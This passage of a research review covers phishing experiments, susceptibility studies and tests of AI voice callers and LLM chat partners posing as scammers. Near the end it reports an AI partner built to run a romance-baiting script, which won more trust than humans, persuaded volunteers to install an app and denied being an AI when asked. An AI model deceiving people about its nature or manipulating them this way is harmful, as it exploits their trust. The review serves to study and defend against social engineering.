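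To find out what does matter, Sommestad and Karlzén looked for comparisons in which one thing changed while the rest stayed roughly the same.

| What changed | Success rate compared with the other email | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A more successful story | 5.9 times | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| An established tactic, such as authority | 2.6 times | 1.8 to 3.7 |
| More adaptation to the recipient | 1.5 times | 1.1 to 2.0 |
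| A riskier request | 0.9 times | 0.3 to 2.5 |

The figure for the story is not quite comparable with the others, because Sommestad and Karlzén decided which story was better after seeing the results, so the ratio could never fall below 1. If two equally good emails each went to 100 people and typically deceived 10 of them, the luckier one would deceive about 1.4 times as many people as the other, on average. But chance can't explain a factor of 5.9. The story seems to matter more than anything else these experiments varied, even if nobody knew beforehand which story would work better.

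One explanation is premise alignment, which is how well a message's story fits the recipient's work and expectations. Greene, Steves and colleagues proposed the idea in *User Context* (2018), a study of four and a half years of phishing exercises with real employees. In one exercise, people who had missed a call found an email about a missed call more believable than people who knew they hadn't. When the story fitted, recipients focused on its convincing parts and paid less attention to signs of deception.

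This agrees with truth-default theory, since an email about a missed call prompts doubt only in someone who hasn't missed one. In the coexisting-choice-criteria model, recipients are more likely to handle a message by routine if it fits their situation.

Premise alignment differs from personalisation. A message can use someone's name and job title and still tell a story that makes no sense to them, while a generic email about a parcel fits anyone waiting for one. Across all the experiments in the meta-analysis, individually addressed and generic emails both succeeded 17 per cent of the time. Adapting the story to a whole group may help more. Burda, Allodi and Zannone (2022), in *Cognition in Social Engineering Empirical Research*, cite an experiment by Holm and colleagues in which a pretext adapted to the recipients quadrupled the success rate.

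Premise alignment may also explain results that seem to be about authority. In an experiment at the West Point military academy, 80 per cent of 400 cadets followed a link in an email about their grade report from a fictitious colonel. The experimenters sent the email at the end of the semester, when cadets were expecting their grades, and thought the timing was essential. They didn't send the same email from a civilian clerk or in the middle of term, so it is unclear how much the colonel's rank contributed.

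The same phishing message can succeed much more often at one time than at another. Cofense, a company that sells simulated phishing, reported that an email about an online order, with an attachment, succeeded with 4.4 per cent of recipients in the first quarter of 2018 and 18.4 per cent in the second.

Suppose that 50 per cent of employees who are expecting an order open the attachment, and 4 per cent of everyone else. For a change in expectations alone to explain the increase from 4.4 to 18.4 per cent, the share of employees expecting an order would have had to rise from about 1 in 100 to about 31 in 100 in three months. That is hard to believe unless the mix of recipients changed too.

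The mix of customers may well have changed. Cofense's success rates were 5.3 per cent in energy companies and 15.0 per cent in health care, so a template can seem to improve because different customers use it. Cofense also says rates depend on how often a company runs simulations and how busy its staff are. Its figures come from ordinary business, not from an experiment, so nobody can separate these causes.

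This makes click rates a poor way for an organisation to judge its progress. If it sends a message relevant to few employees in spring and one relevant to many in autumn, its click rate will rise even if staff have become more careful.

### What a click leaves unmeasured

Researchers disagree about what counts as falling for phishing. Some count a click on the link, while others include giving a password to the fraudulent site (Hable et al., 2024, *Contextual Influences on Phishing Susceptibility*).

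Burda and colleagues point out that a click alone is no longer a great risk, because modern browsers and operating systems block most attacks that work just by loading a page. Yet some researchers write as if a click installed malicious software, without measuring whether it could have. Experiments that also measure whether people take the next step after clicking generally report lower success rates.

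In Sommestad and Karlzén's meta-analysis, clicking averaged 24 per cent and giving a password 21 per cent. The two averages come from different experiments with different messages and recipients, so the small gap doesn't show that almost everyone who clicked went on to log in. Running a program averaged only 2 per cent, far below the 12 in 26 who ran one for the Twente callers. A live caller may be part of the reason. The Twente rate also covers only people who answered the phone, while an email rate usually includes people who never opened the message.

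This second difference can be large. Only 10 of the 48 papers fully checked whether the emails had arrived, and only 5 checked whether people had read them. In one experiment, about 40 per cent of recipients clicked on the link in a genuine email, and between 14 and 17 per cent clicked in the phishing tests. The phishing rates were therefore more than a third of the rate for the genuine email, though they look modest as a share of all recipients.

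Few experiments recorded whether anyone reported the message, even though one employee who calls the security team can protect all the others. At Arizona State, the journalism school noticed the scam calls within three hours and soon warned its whole staff.

### The ethics of deceiving people

Harris and colleagues asked for consent first, but researchers usually can't, because people who expect a trick behave differently. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz explain that an ethical experiment must not expose participants to any risk, but that the safeguards may make its success rate higher or lower than a real attacker's.

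Tu and colleagues ran into this problem. They asked for only four digits of the Social Security number and recorded none of them. Some people who would have refused to give all nine digits may have felt safe giving four, while others found the small request suspicious. The university's human resources department refused to let the team use its name, so they invented a payroll office. After complaints, the university's ethics board paused the calls for about 12 hours.

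At Indiana, the deception also affected people who weren't targets. Jagatic and colleagues sent the phishing emails under the names and addresses of 810 students, some of whom thought a virus had infected their computers. The team told everyone about the experiment afterwards and opened an anonymous online forum. Most posts supported the experiment, and the campus support centre received only 30 complaints, but some students called it unethical or illegal and wanted the researchers fired or expelled. Nobody on the forum admitted being deceived, though many wrote on behalf of friends who had been. Surveys that ask people whether phishing has ever worked on them probably miss many victims who are likewise unwilling to admit it.

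Most researchers report little about the ethics of their experiments. Of the 48 papers in Sommestad and Karlzén's meta-analysis, 18 mention approval from an ethics board, 17 report that the researchers told participants the truth afterwards, and 3 clearly describe informed consent. Some researchers may have taken these steps without reporting them. Only 8 of the papers clearly describe a control group.

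### How little researchers have studied pretexts

Burda and colleagues reviewed 169 articles that tested 735 hypotheses about social engineering, and concluded that researchers had only "marginally investigated" the effects of different pretexts. Among the email experiments, 40 examined persuasion principles and 23 examined the pretext. Most of the articles focused on personal characteristics such as age and experience. The recipient's circumstances at the time of the attack received much less attention, although premise alignment depends on them.

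This is an odd distribution of effort if the story matters as much as the meta-analysis suggests. Part of the reason is probably that a researcher can add a deadline to an email without changing anything else, while a new pretext usually changes the sender, the request and the details. When payroll calls beat tax calls in Arizona, the payroll story was more familiar and concerned the employee's own workplace, and the tax story had been in the news as a scam, so researchers couldn't tell which of these differences mattered. They could learn more by writing dozens of stories, asking some employees how well each one fits their work, and sending the stories at random to others.

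The evidence is also narrow in other ways. Almost half of the articles used students. Of the field experiments, 61 used email, 5 used voice calls and 1 took place in person. Only nine articles involved a real exchange between attacker and target, as on a help-desk call, and those experiments didn't closely examine what the exchange contributed. Just four articles dealt with attacks on specific individuals, which take an attacker the most work to prepare by hand.

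## Who is more easily deceived: questionnaires and judgement tests

Field experiments on phishing mostly compare messages, but other studies compare people to find out why one employee pays a fake invoice that a colleague deletes. In some, participants sort genuine emails from deceptive ones. In others, they fill in questionnaires about their personality and habits, and say which scams they have fallen for. The researchers then check whether the scores correlate with age, knowledge, trust and other traits.

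These studies usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. If trust and clicking had a correlation of 0.3, trust would account for 9 per cent of the differences in how much people click.

### Telling messages apart and being suspicious

Someone who deletes every email will never fall for phishing, but that doesn't make her good at spotting it. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of message apart, from bias, the readiness to call any message fake. Both are calculated from the hit rate, H, which is the share of phishing emails that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of genuine emails that she flags.

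Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A person with a d′ of 0 flags fake emails no more often than genuine ones. A negative c means the person leans towards suspicion, and a positive c means they lean towards trust.

Suppose one clerk at the furniture company flags 80 per cent of phishing emails and 20 per cent of genuine ones, which gives her a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. A colleague who flags 91 per cent of the phishing emails and 37 per cent of the genuine ones also has a d′ of about 1.7, but her c is about −0.5. The colleague would score higher on a test made up only of phishing emails, but only because she is more suspicious.

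Suspicion produces many false alarms when phishing is rare. If 1 per cent of 1,000 emails are malicious, the first clerk flags 8 of the 10 malicious emails and 198 of the 990 genuine ones, so only about 4 in 100 of her flags are right. Her colleague catches one more malicious email but raises about 168 more false alarms. For half of the first clerk's flags to be right, she could flag only 8 genuine emails while still catching the same 8 malicious ones, which would take a d′ of about 3.2. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) tested 224 university students and staff, and those who worked at their own pace averaged a d′ of 1.19.

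Most sorting tests use equal numbers of fake and genuine emails, so they reward a level of suspicion that would be impractical in ordinary work. Even suspicious people may do badly. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) reports two online experiments in which participants acted cautiously but told fake messages from genuine ones so poorly that they remained vulnerable.

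### What sorting tests find

Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, gave 150 psychology students 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones, all adapted from real messages, to sort on behalf of an imaginary PhD student. The students rated how malicious each email seemed and chose to keep it, bin it or look into it further. Looking further into an email counted as correct whether it was phishing or genuine. By this measure, the students handled 73.9 per cent of the phishing emails and 78.1 per cent of the genuine ones correctly. The most successful fake, which 54 per cent of the students kept, was 1,075 words long and had language mistakes and a suspicious sender address.

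Students who caught more of the phishing emails tended to keep fewer of the genuine ones (r = −0.29), as one would expect if they differed in how suspicious they were of emails in general as well as in how well they could tell the two kinds apart.

Kleitman and colleagues report that their model explains 54 per cent of the variation in how well students handled phishing emails. But 33 of those 54 percentage points come from the students' own ratings of how malicious the same emails seemed, and people can be expected to keep emails they consider harmless. Everything else in the model, including gender, first language, verbal reasoning, knowledge and confidence, explains the other 21 points. For genuine emails, the model explains 41 per cent of the variation, of which 28 points come from the ratings.

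Students who did better on a test of verbal analogies were better at identifying both phishing emails (r = 0.28) and genuine ones (r = 0.24), which suggests that they could tell the two apart better and weren't just more suspicious. Those who could define phishing accurately caught more of it (r = 0.32). Students' opinion of their own skill was a weaker predictor (r = 0.16). Students who had noticed the padlock icon in their browser caught 77 per cent of phishing emails, compared with 70 per cent for those who hadn't. The test showed only still images of emails, so the padlock itself can't explain the difference, and noticing it is probably a sign of general familiarity with computers.

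In a study by Jones, Towse and colleagues, participants judged 68 per cent of 36 emails correctly. Some people had only five minutes for the whole set, while the others typically took 10 to 15. Time pressure reduced d′, a measure of how well people tell fake emails from genuine ones, from 1.19 to 1.00. With that reduction, someone with no bias towards either answer would catch 69 per cent of fakes instead of 72, and wrongly flag 31 per cent of genuine emails instead of 28. Time pressure accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation.

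About half of the participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, three problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who resisted the obvious answers were better at telling the emails apart (r = 0.26, accounting for 7 per cent of the variation). Sensation seeking was also a modest predictor.

### Why the findings on personality conflict

Kleitman and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people who scored high on openness were better at detecting phishing and another in which they were worse. One team found that agreeable, open and extraverted people were more susceptible, while another found a link only with conscientiousness. When Kleitman and colleagues tested six personality traits, the traits' correlations with detecting phishing ranged from −0.04 to 0.10, all small enough to be due to chance. Jones, Towse and colleagues also found no reliable link with any of the five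 standard personality factors.

Chance can produce such a pattern. If a researcher tests five traits that have no bearing on clicking, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find a link.

Many of the conflicting studies tested each person with only one or a few emails, which is a very weak test. The 20 phishing emails in Kleitman and colleagues' task gave a consistent overall score (a reliability of 0.80 out of 1), but this implies an average correlation of only about 0.17 between students' answers to any two emails. If a trait truly had a correlation of 0.3 with susceptibility, a 20-email test would show a correlation of about 0.27 and a one-email test about 0.12, which a small study would usually miss.

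*Understanding Social Engineering Victimisation on Social Networking Sites* (2025), a review of 47 works, counted 90 factors that researchers had linked to falling victim, and it also found contradictory results. It reports that connecting with strangers is strongly linked to falling for phishing. This could reflect exposure more than gullibility, because people with more strangers among their contacts have more chances to meet a fraudster.

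Results on gender are mixed as well. Earlier studies mostly found women more susceptible than men, partly because of differences in technical knowledge and training, but Kleitman and colleagues found no reliable difference.

### Questionnaires about scams

*We will make you like our research* (Modic, Anderson and Palomäki, 2018) presents a questionnaire that measures how easily a person is persuaded. Its 54 items cover ten tendencies, such as low self-control, a need to be consistent, sensitivity to what others think and a taste for unusual products. The researchers developed it with 779 paid online workers, then tested it on 6,609 volunteers recruited through the BBC Future website, most of them men with university degrees.

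The volunteers said how plausible they had found ten kinds of scam, such as lottery wins and suspiciously cheap rentals. They also said whether they had responded to any in the past three years and whether they had lost anything. Of the 6,609 volunteers, 42 per cent had responded and 22 per cent had lost something. The questionnaire explained about 10 per cent of the variation in whether people found any of the scams plausible. The questionnaire and plausibility together explained about 7 per cent of the variation in whether they responded.

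For losses the figure rises to 31 per cent, but mostly because that model also includes whether people had responded. Those who had responded had about 12 times the odds of having lost something. After allowing for this, only one of the ten tendencies, the need for uniqueness, had a statistically significant link to losses, and it was tiny. Personality may influence who responds to a scammer, but it seems to have little to do with who then loses money.

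All of these answers depend on memory and honesty. Only about 18 per cent of the volunteers who rated the scams called any of them plausible, yet 42 per cent of the whole sample had responded to at least one. Some of those who responded probably did so out of curiosity, and others may have convinced themselves afterwards that they had never believed the scam. Being defrauded may also change how someone answers questions about self-control.

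*The Role of Health Concerns in Phishing Susceptibility* (Abdelhamid, 2020) reports much stronger results. Abdelhamid showed 200 online participants one phishing email about health care, without telling them whether it was genuine, and asked if they intended to click. His model explained 36.9 per cent of the variation in their answers. Risk-taking was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.345, against 0.14 for a disposition to trust others. If the traits were unrelated to one another, risk-taking would explain about 12 per cent of the variation and trust about 2 per cent. Women said they were more likely to click than men did.

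These figures probably exaggerate the role of personality. Participants rated their traits and their intention on similar scales in one sitting, so a habit of ticking high numbers will produce a correlation by itself. The study also included no genuine email, so it can't separate people who are easily fooled from people who click on most things.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting User Susceptibility to Phishing Based on Multidimensional Features*, used the answers of 1,105 volunteers to train software to identify the susceptible ones, and its best accuracy was 89 per cent. How good that is depends on what share of the volunteers were susceptible. If 80 per cent were, a program that labelled everyone susceptible would be 80 per cent accurate. The study measured susceptibility by asking volunteers to judge seven emails, so the software predicted test answers rather than behaviour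 at work.

### Older adults

The FBI counted 92,371 older fraud victims in the United States in 2021, with losses of $1.7 billion. Older people often have more savings to lose, so these losses don't show that they are easier to deceive.

Field experiments have consistently found that older people fall for more simulated phishing, according to Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*. Laboratory results are mixed. In one study older people were worse at telling phishing from safe emails, in another they detected more of the phishing, and in a third young adults gave more information to fake websites. The first two results may be compatible, because an older person who flags more emails of every kind will catch more phishing and can still be worse at telling it from safe email.

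Pehlivanoglu and colleagues asked 182 adults, aged 18 to 90, to rate 40 emails for suspiciousness. The same people also received 60 simulated phishing emails in their personal inboxes over 30 days, without knowing that these were part of the study. Older participants did worse on both tests. Kleitman and colleagues found no effect of age, but nearly all their students were about 20, so they couldn't have detected one.

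The decline was sharpest among older people with poor working memory who carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Only 46 participants carried it, and the team tested seven mental abilities, which gives about a 30 per cent chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Working memory stood out in both settings, which makes luck less likely, but a larger study needs to confirm the result.

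### From the test to the inbox

Scores on the sorting test weakly predicted what Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' participants did with their own email (r = −0.21, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.35 to −0.07), accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in real behaviour. The correlation may be weak partly because the inbox measure counted how many of three actions a person had taken at least once: opening an email, clicking on a link and submitting information. Someone who opened a single email and deleted it therefore scored as more susceptible than someone who opened none.

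Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, found an even weaker relationship between test scores and real outcomes. They gave a sorting test to people who had agreed to let researchers log activity on their home computers. People with higher scores also said they intended to behave more securely, but their computers were no freer of malicious software, files and links. Malicious software arrives by many routes besides phishing, so the test may still be useful. But the study shows that two measures of what people say or do when asked can agree with each other and still fail to predict what happens later.

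Embrey and Kaivanto object that signal detection models assume each person always decides in the same way. In their model, a sorting test measures only how well people deliberate, and people may not be deliberating when they click.

If so, people should also do worse in their inboxes than in tests, but the evidence is unclear. Participants misjudged 26 per cent of the phishing emails in Kleitman and colleagues' test and 33 per cent in that of Jones, Towse and colleagues, while the average success rate in Sommestad and Karlzén's field experiments was 21 per cent. But many people never open the message. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large university. Employees opened only 35 per cent of the emails for which opening was tracked, and clicked on 12.5 per cent of all the emails. That suggests roughly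 a third of those who opened an email clicked, which is similar to the error rates in the tests.

The table gives the share of variation that each factor explains, with approximate figures for Abdelhamid.

| Factor | Study | People | What it predicted | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate definition of phishing | Kleitman and colleagues | 150 | Phishing emails caught | 10% |
| Verbal reasoning | Kleitman and colleagues | 150 | Phishing emails caught | 8% |
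| Self-rated skill | Kleitman and colleagues | 150 | Phishing emails caught | 3% |
| Any one of six personality traits | Kleitman and colleagues | 150 | Phishing emails caught | 1% or less |
| Cognitive reflection | Jones, Towse and colleagues | 112 | Sensitivity (d′) | 7% |
| Time pressure | Jones, Towse and colleagues | 224 | Sensitivity (d′) | 3% |
| Persuasion questionnaire, total score | Modic and colleagues | about 5,600 | How plausible scams seemed | 5% |
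| Risk-taking | Abdelhamid | 200 | Stated intention to click | about 12% |
| Disposition to trust | Abdelhamid | 200 | Stated intention to click | about 2% |
| Sorting-test score | Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 182 | Behaviour in own inbox | 4% |

### The person or the situation

Some researchers think certain people remain more susceptible than others over time. The best evidence comes from Hydari and colleagues, who followed 19,341 university employees from 2016 to 2020. Employees who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next one 20.0 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for those who hadn't.

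A gap like this has two possible causes. Some people may be more prone to click, or the first click and the training page that followed it may have changed how they behaved. Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click raises the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, depending on the method. When they adjusted only for the campaign, the estimate was 11.6 points. They conclude that stable differences between people account for most of the repeat clicking. The lower estimate supports this, but on the higher one, which they regard as a likely upper limit, stable differences would explain only about 40 per cent of the gap.

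A stable difference needn't be a personality trait. Someone whose job is to open invoices from strangers will click more than a gardener for as long as she holds that job. The effect of an earlier click was 4.1 points when the next email used none of the same persuasion cues and 11.1 points when it used exactly the same ones, so some people may be vulnerable to one kind of story rather than to phishing in general.

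Other researchers argue that the situation matters more, and that anyone can be caught at the wrong moment. Premise alignment is the strongest evidence for this. The difficulty of the message also matters. Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs (2024) found in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal* that ratings on the Phish Scale, a NIST method for judging how hard a phishing email is to spot, closely matched click rates at a university.

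The evidence on workload is less consistent. In two online experiments, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that people judged emails less accurately when they had to hold more in memory. *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* (Parker, 2025) reports nearly 1,000 participants. A study of phishing simulations in health care also found that busier staff clicked more. But in another study, people under a high mental load were less susceptible, apparently because the load came from checking whether emails were genuine.

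*The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) came closer to office conditions. Its 26 participants had to stand in for a sick colleague and organise an event from her inbox, with 15 emails in one 15-minute session and 30 in another. Each session included two phishing emails, without warning. In the busy session people spent half as long reading, yet they didn't click on more phishing overall. They became more likely to click on phishing that seemed relevant to the task than on phishing that didn't. This pattern comes from a very small study and was found only by searching the data afterwards, but it makes sense that a busy person would ignore random scams along with other irrelevant emails and still be exposed to a scam that resembles her work.

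Both views are partly right. Traits show up in a person's average over many emails, but the situation largely decides any single click. In Hydari and colleagues' data, clicks on one email and the next have a correlation of only about 0.12, close to the 0.17 between answers to two emails in Kleitman and colleagues' test. This limits what an organisation can gain by singling out its worst clickers. Of 1,000 employees, about 125 would click on one test email. On the next, about 25 of those 125 would click again, along with about 81 of the 875 who had resisted the first time. About three-quarters of the clicks on the second email would therefore come from people who had not clicked on the first.

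Careful people are also at risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose one employee clicks on 5 per cent of phishing emails and another on 25 per cent. After one email, the second is five times as likely to have clicked. After 20 emails, if each click is independent, the second has almost certainly clicked at least once, and the first has a 64 per cent chance of having done so.

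## Experiments with AI voices and AI conversation partners

A caller has to answer questions, and a false friend has to remember what the target said yesterday, so until recently these conversations needed a person. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, can now write the messages and hold the conversations, and speech software can give them a voice. Several teams have tested how people respond, and some compared the AI with humans in the same role.

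### Ratings of recorded scam calls

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on AI callers, with 4,100 people chosen to represent American adults who use the internet. They randomly assigned each person to one of 37 conditions. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript, rather than receiving a phone call, and rated it on five-point scales. The voices came from six leading AI systems and from human callers. Some recordings were innocent conversations, and the others told one of five scam stories, about a credit card, an email account, a donation, a grandmother and the police, or a sister in distress. For the sister, software cloned a particular person's voice.

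Overall, 16.5 per cent of people said that they would comply with the scammer's request or weren't sure, compared with 36.1 per cent for the cloned sister. The odds of complying were about 3 times as high for the donation story as for the credit card story, 3.1 times as high for the grandmother and 5.3 times as high for the sister. The odds for the email account story were not reliably different from those for the credit card story. These odds imply that just under 10 per cent would or might have complied with the credit card call, so the sister's call was nearly four times as effective.

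The experiment can't separate the effect of the cloned voice from that of the family emergency, because both came in the same call. Human callers did nearly as well with the donation story (32.6 per cent), and got 24.1 per cent with the grandmother story. The credit card, email and donation calls all used the same five AI voices, so the differences between them must come from the story. This agrees with the phishing experiments, where a better story mattered more than anything else researchers varied.

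The 36.1 per cent figure could be too low or too high for a real attack. Everyone in a condition presumably heard the same recording, so listeners had to imagine that a stranger's voice belonged to their sister. A clone of her voice might frighten them far more. But the figure includes people who were unsure, and an unsure person at home can hang up and phone her. People also predict their own behaviour poorly, as the office-key experiment at Twente showed.

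How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than anything else listeners rated. It was a better predictor than how human the voice sounded, whether or not listeners thought they were hearing an AI. Heiding and colleagues infer that a scam's content and delivery matter more than a perfect voice. They may be right, but this is weak evidence. Someone who has just decided that she might send the money will naturally call the caller persuasive, so the ratings of persuasiveness and compliance partly measure the same thing.

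A firmer result is that scam stories lowered every rating, including how human the voice sounded, and the same pattern appeared with transcripts. People became suspicious because of what the caller wanted, and that suspicion changed how they heard the voice.

### Can people recognise a synthetic voice?

Listeners in this experiment correctly labelled 70.3 per cent of the AI voices as AI, but they also labelled the human callers as AI 54.2 to 75.7 per cent of the time, depending on the recording. That gives a sensitivity (d′) somewhere between −0.2 and 0.4, where 0 means no ability to tell the two apart. The high score on AI voices therefore mostly reflects a tendency to label any voice as AI. People who often used AI were no better at spotting AI voices (51.2 per cent) than people who never did (54.4 per cent).

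Listeners did even worse in a much smaller test. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 scam-call clips, eight synthetic and eight recorded by humans. Listeners were right 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Most took six of the AI clips for human and five of the human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words, rhythm and emotion, all of which the AI voices reproduced, and were often fairly confident when wrong. Bhatti and colleagues report a sensitivity of about 0, although 37.5 per cent on an evenly divided test works out at roughly −0.6. With so few clips, the score probably depends a lot on which ones they chose.

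*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on voices from 138 speech systems and compared them with a similar test from 2021. The share of fake voices that people detected barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but the share of genuine voices they accepted fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. Müller concludes that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have come to distrust real speech.

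His figures suggest that listeners became both more suspicious and worse at telling fake voices from real ones. If they had only become more suspicious and kept their 2021 level of skill, they would have caught about 80 per cent of the fakes, but they caught 71 per cent. Their sensitivity fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, presumably because the fakes improved. The most convincing voices came from commercial systems and those built on language models, and listeners caught only 61 to 66 per cent of them.

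As with email, this much distrust is a problem because when fakes are rare, most of the callers people flag will be genuine. Müller's detection software did much better, with over 94.5 per cent accuracy in every condition. But if 10 of every 1,000 calls were fake, it could still flag about 54 genuine callers along with 9 or 10 fakes.

These tests also don't measure whether people can tell whose voice they are hearing, which matters most when a relative seems to be calling. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) points out that earlier listening tests, with accuracies of 73 to 80 per cent, asked only whether a voice was real. A woman who thinks she recognises her sister is unlikely to ask herself whether the voice sounds natural.

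### Live calls from an AI

Judging a recording is much easier than handling a call. For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built an automated caller from publicly available AI services and had it phone 240 people recruited online. Each participant played the secretary of an invented company and had a sheet of fictitious company information, including the chief executive's direct number and the secretary's own password and Social Security number.

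Each secretary got three calls in random order. Two were harmless, such as a courier asking for the address. In the other, the caller posed as a partner company's chief executive, an IT specialist or someone from human resources, and tried to get one of the three secrets. The participants didn't know that any caller had bad intentions or that the callers were AI.

Figueiredo and colleagues ran the experiment on four groups of 60, giving each a stronger warning than the last. The table shows how many people in each group gave away the secret.

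| Instructions to the secretary | Chief executive's number | Social Security number | Username and password | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
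| Be careful, because phone attackers have already deceived the company | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Of the 240 people, 124 (52 per cent) disclosed the secret. The general warning about sensitive information did almost nothing to protect the chief executive's phone number, perhaps because a phone number doesn't feel like a secret. When the instructions listed direct numbers as an example, disclosures fell from 17 in a group of 20 to 8 in another group of 20. The groups were small, and Figueiredo and colleagues ran the four groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

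People who kept the secret did so in two main ways. About a quarter of all participants refused outright. Another 48 put the AI caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or telling it to email the company, and the AI then hung up.

The role-play probably exaggerated how much people give away. When the AI asked 80 participants playing secretaries for a Social Security number, half gave it, but when Harris and colleagues asked 58 students for their own numbers, only one did. Revealing an invented number does no harm, and participants who have agreed to play a helpful secretary may think that answering is the task. One person who gave out the chief executive's number said afterwards that their real employer never does so.

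Many participants seem to have known they were talking to a machine. After the researchers revealed this, 82 per cent said they had realised it at once or after a few exchanges, though some may have claimed this only in hindsight. If these accounts are accurate, at least 81 people gave away a secret during an experiment in which they had recognised the caller as AI. Companies also use automated callers for honest business, so a synthetic voice doesn't necessarily make a request look fraudulent.

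Participants who found the voice more realistic were slightly more likely to disclose the secret, and realism accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. Successful calls were shorter, averaging 92 seconds against 109 for all attempts. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer call gives the target more chances to notice something wrong. It's just as likely that suspicious people lengthen the call by asking more questions.

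Some of the caller's weaknesses were technical. It paused for about two seconds before replying, and it interrupted people who were reading out a password letter by letter. When a participant tested it by asking for the chief executive's name, it invented one, and the participant ended the call. A human impostor can make the same mistake, but he can also say he has forgotten the name and change the subject.

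Figueiredo and colleagues used a model from late 2023, which developers have since replaced many times, so these faults are weak evidence about current systems. They also did not compare the AI with a human caller. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) makes that comparison for legitimate sales calls. It reports that an AI agent modelled on good salespeople matched humans on the routine parts of a call but did worse when the customer needed complex persuasion.

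### A week of messages

Text is easier for an AI than speech because nobody hears a delay or an odd tone. Zhan and Such (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chat with ordinary chatbots or with ones designed to draw out personal information. The chatbots designed for this collected significantly more personal information. Those that took a social approach to privacy worked best and made people feel less at risk.

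Targets of romance-baiting believe they are talking to a person. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam-compound insiders, tested whether an AI could do the trust-building part of the scam. They recruited 36 volunteers through a university community and its networks. Four took part only in a pilot, and 10 of the other 32 withdrew, mostly for lack of time or interest, leaving 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries.

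Gressel and colleagues told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a human and the other was an AI, which ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was an AI until the end. Both partners presented themselves as someone of the opposite sex, kept the friendship platonic and followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, but each had their own persona and topics. The AI sent short messages, waited before replying and made occasional typing mistakes.

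The human partners were university staff who chatted as part of their regular work, after six hours of training over two days. On the seventh day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app. The app stood in for the fake trading platform that a real scammer would steer a victim to.

With the AI, 46 per cent of volunteers (about 10 people) installed the app, compared with 18 per cent (about 4 people) with the human partner. Volunteers also rated each partner on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure trust and connection. The AI's overall score was significantly higher (p = 0.007, so chance alone would produce such a gap about 7 times in 1,000). The clearest differences were in emotional trust and in feeling connected. The AI also scored higher on how reliable it seemed, but that gap could have been chance.

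Volunteers sent the AI between 70 and 80 per cent of all their messages. One described it as "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say", and another called its company "almost addictive". These comments describe the attentiveness and warmth that Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal think matter most early in a relationship. An AI can keep this up every day, while a member of staff with other work may run out of questions within a few days.

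Some volunteers briefly suspected that the AI wasn't human, usually because it knew so much. When one asked, it denied using AI and said it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. It also forgot a volunteer's name and once introduced itself again, but a simple apology was enough to repair these mistakes. Levine's truth-default theory predicts this, because people go back to believing when their reason for doubt is weak.

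After Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. Choosing between two partners may also be easier than the question the volunteers faced during the week, because someone can notice that one friend is more tireless than another without wondering whether she is a machine.

The comparison is flawed because the human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI partner a productivity app, each with a different pretext. A productivity app may simply sound more useful. Gressel and colleagues should have swapped the apps between partners for half of the volunteers, which would have required no extra resources.

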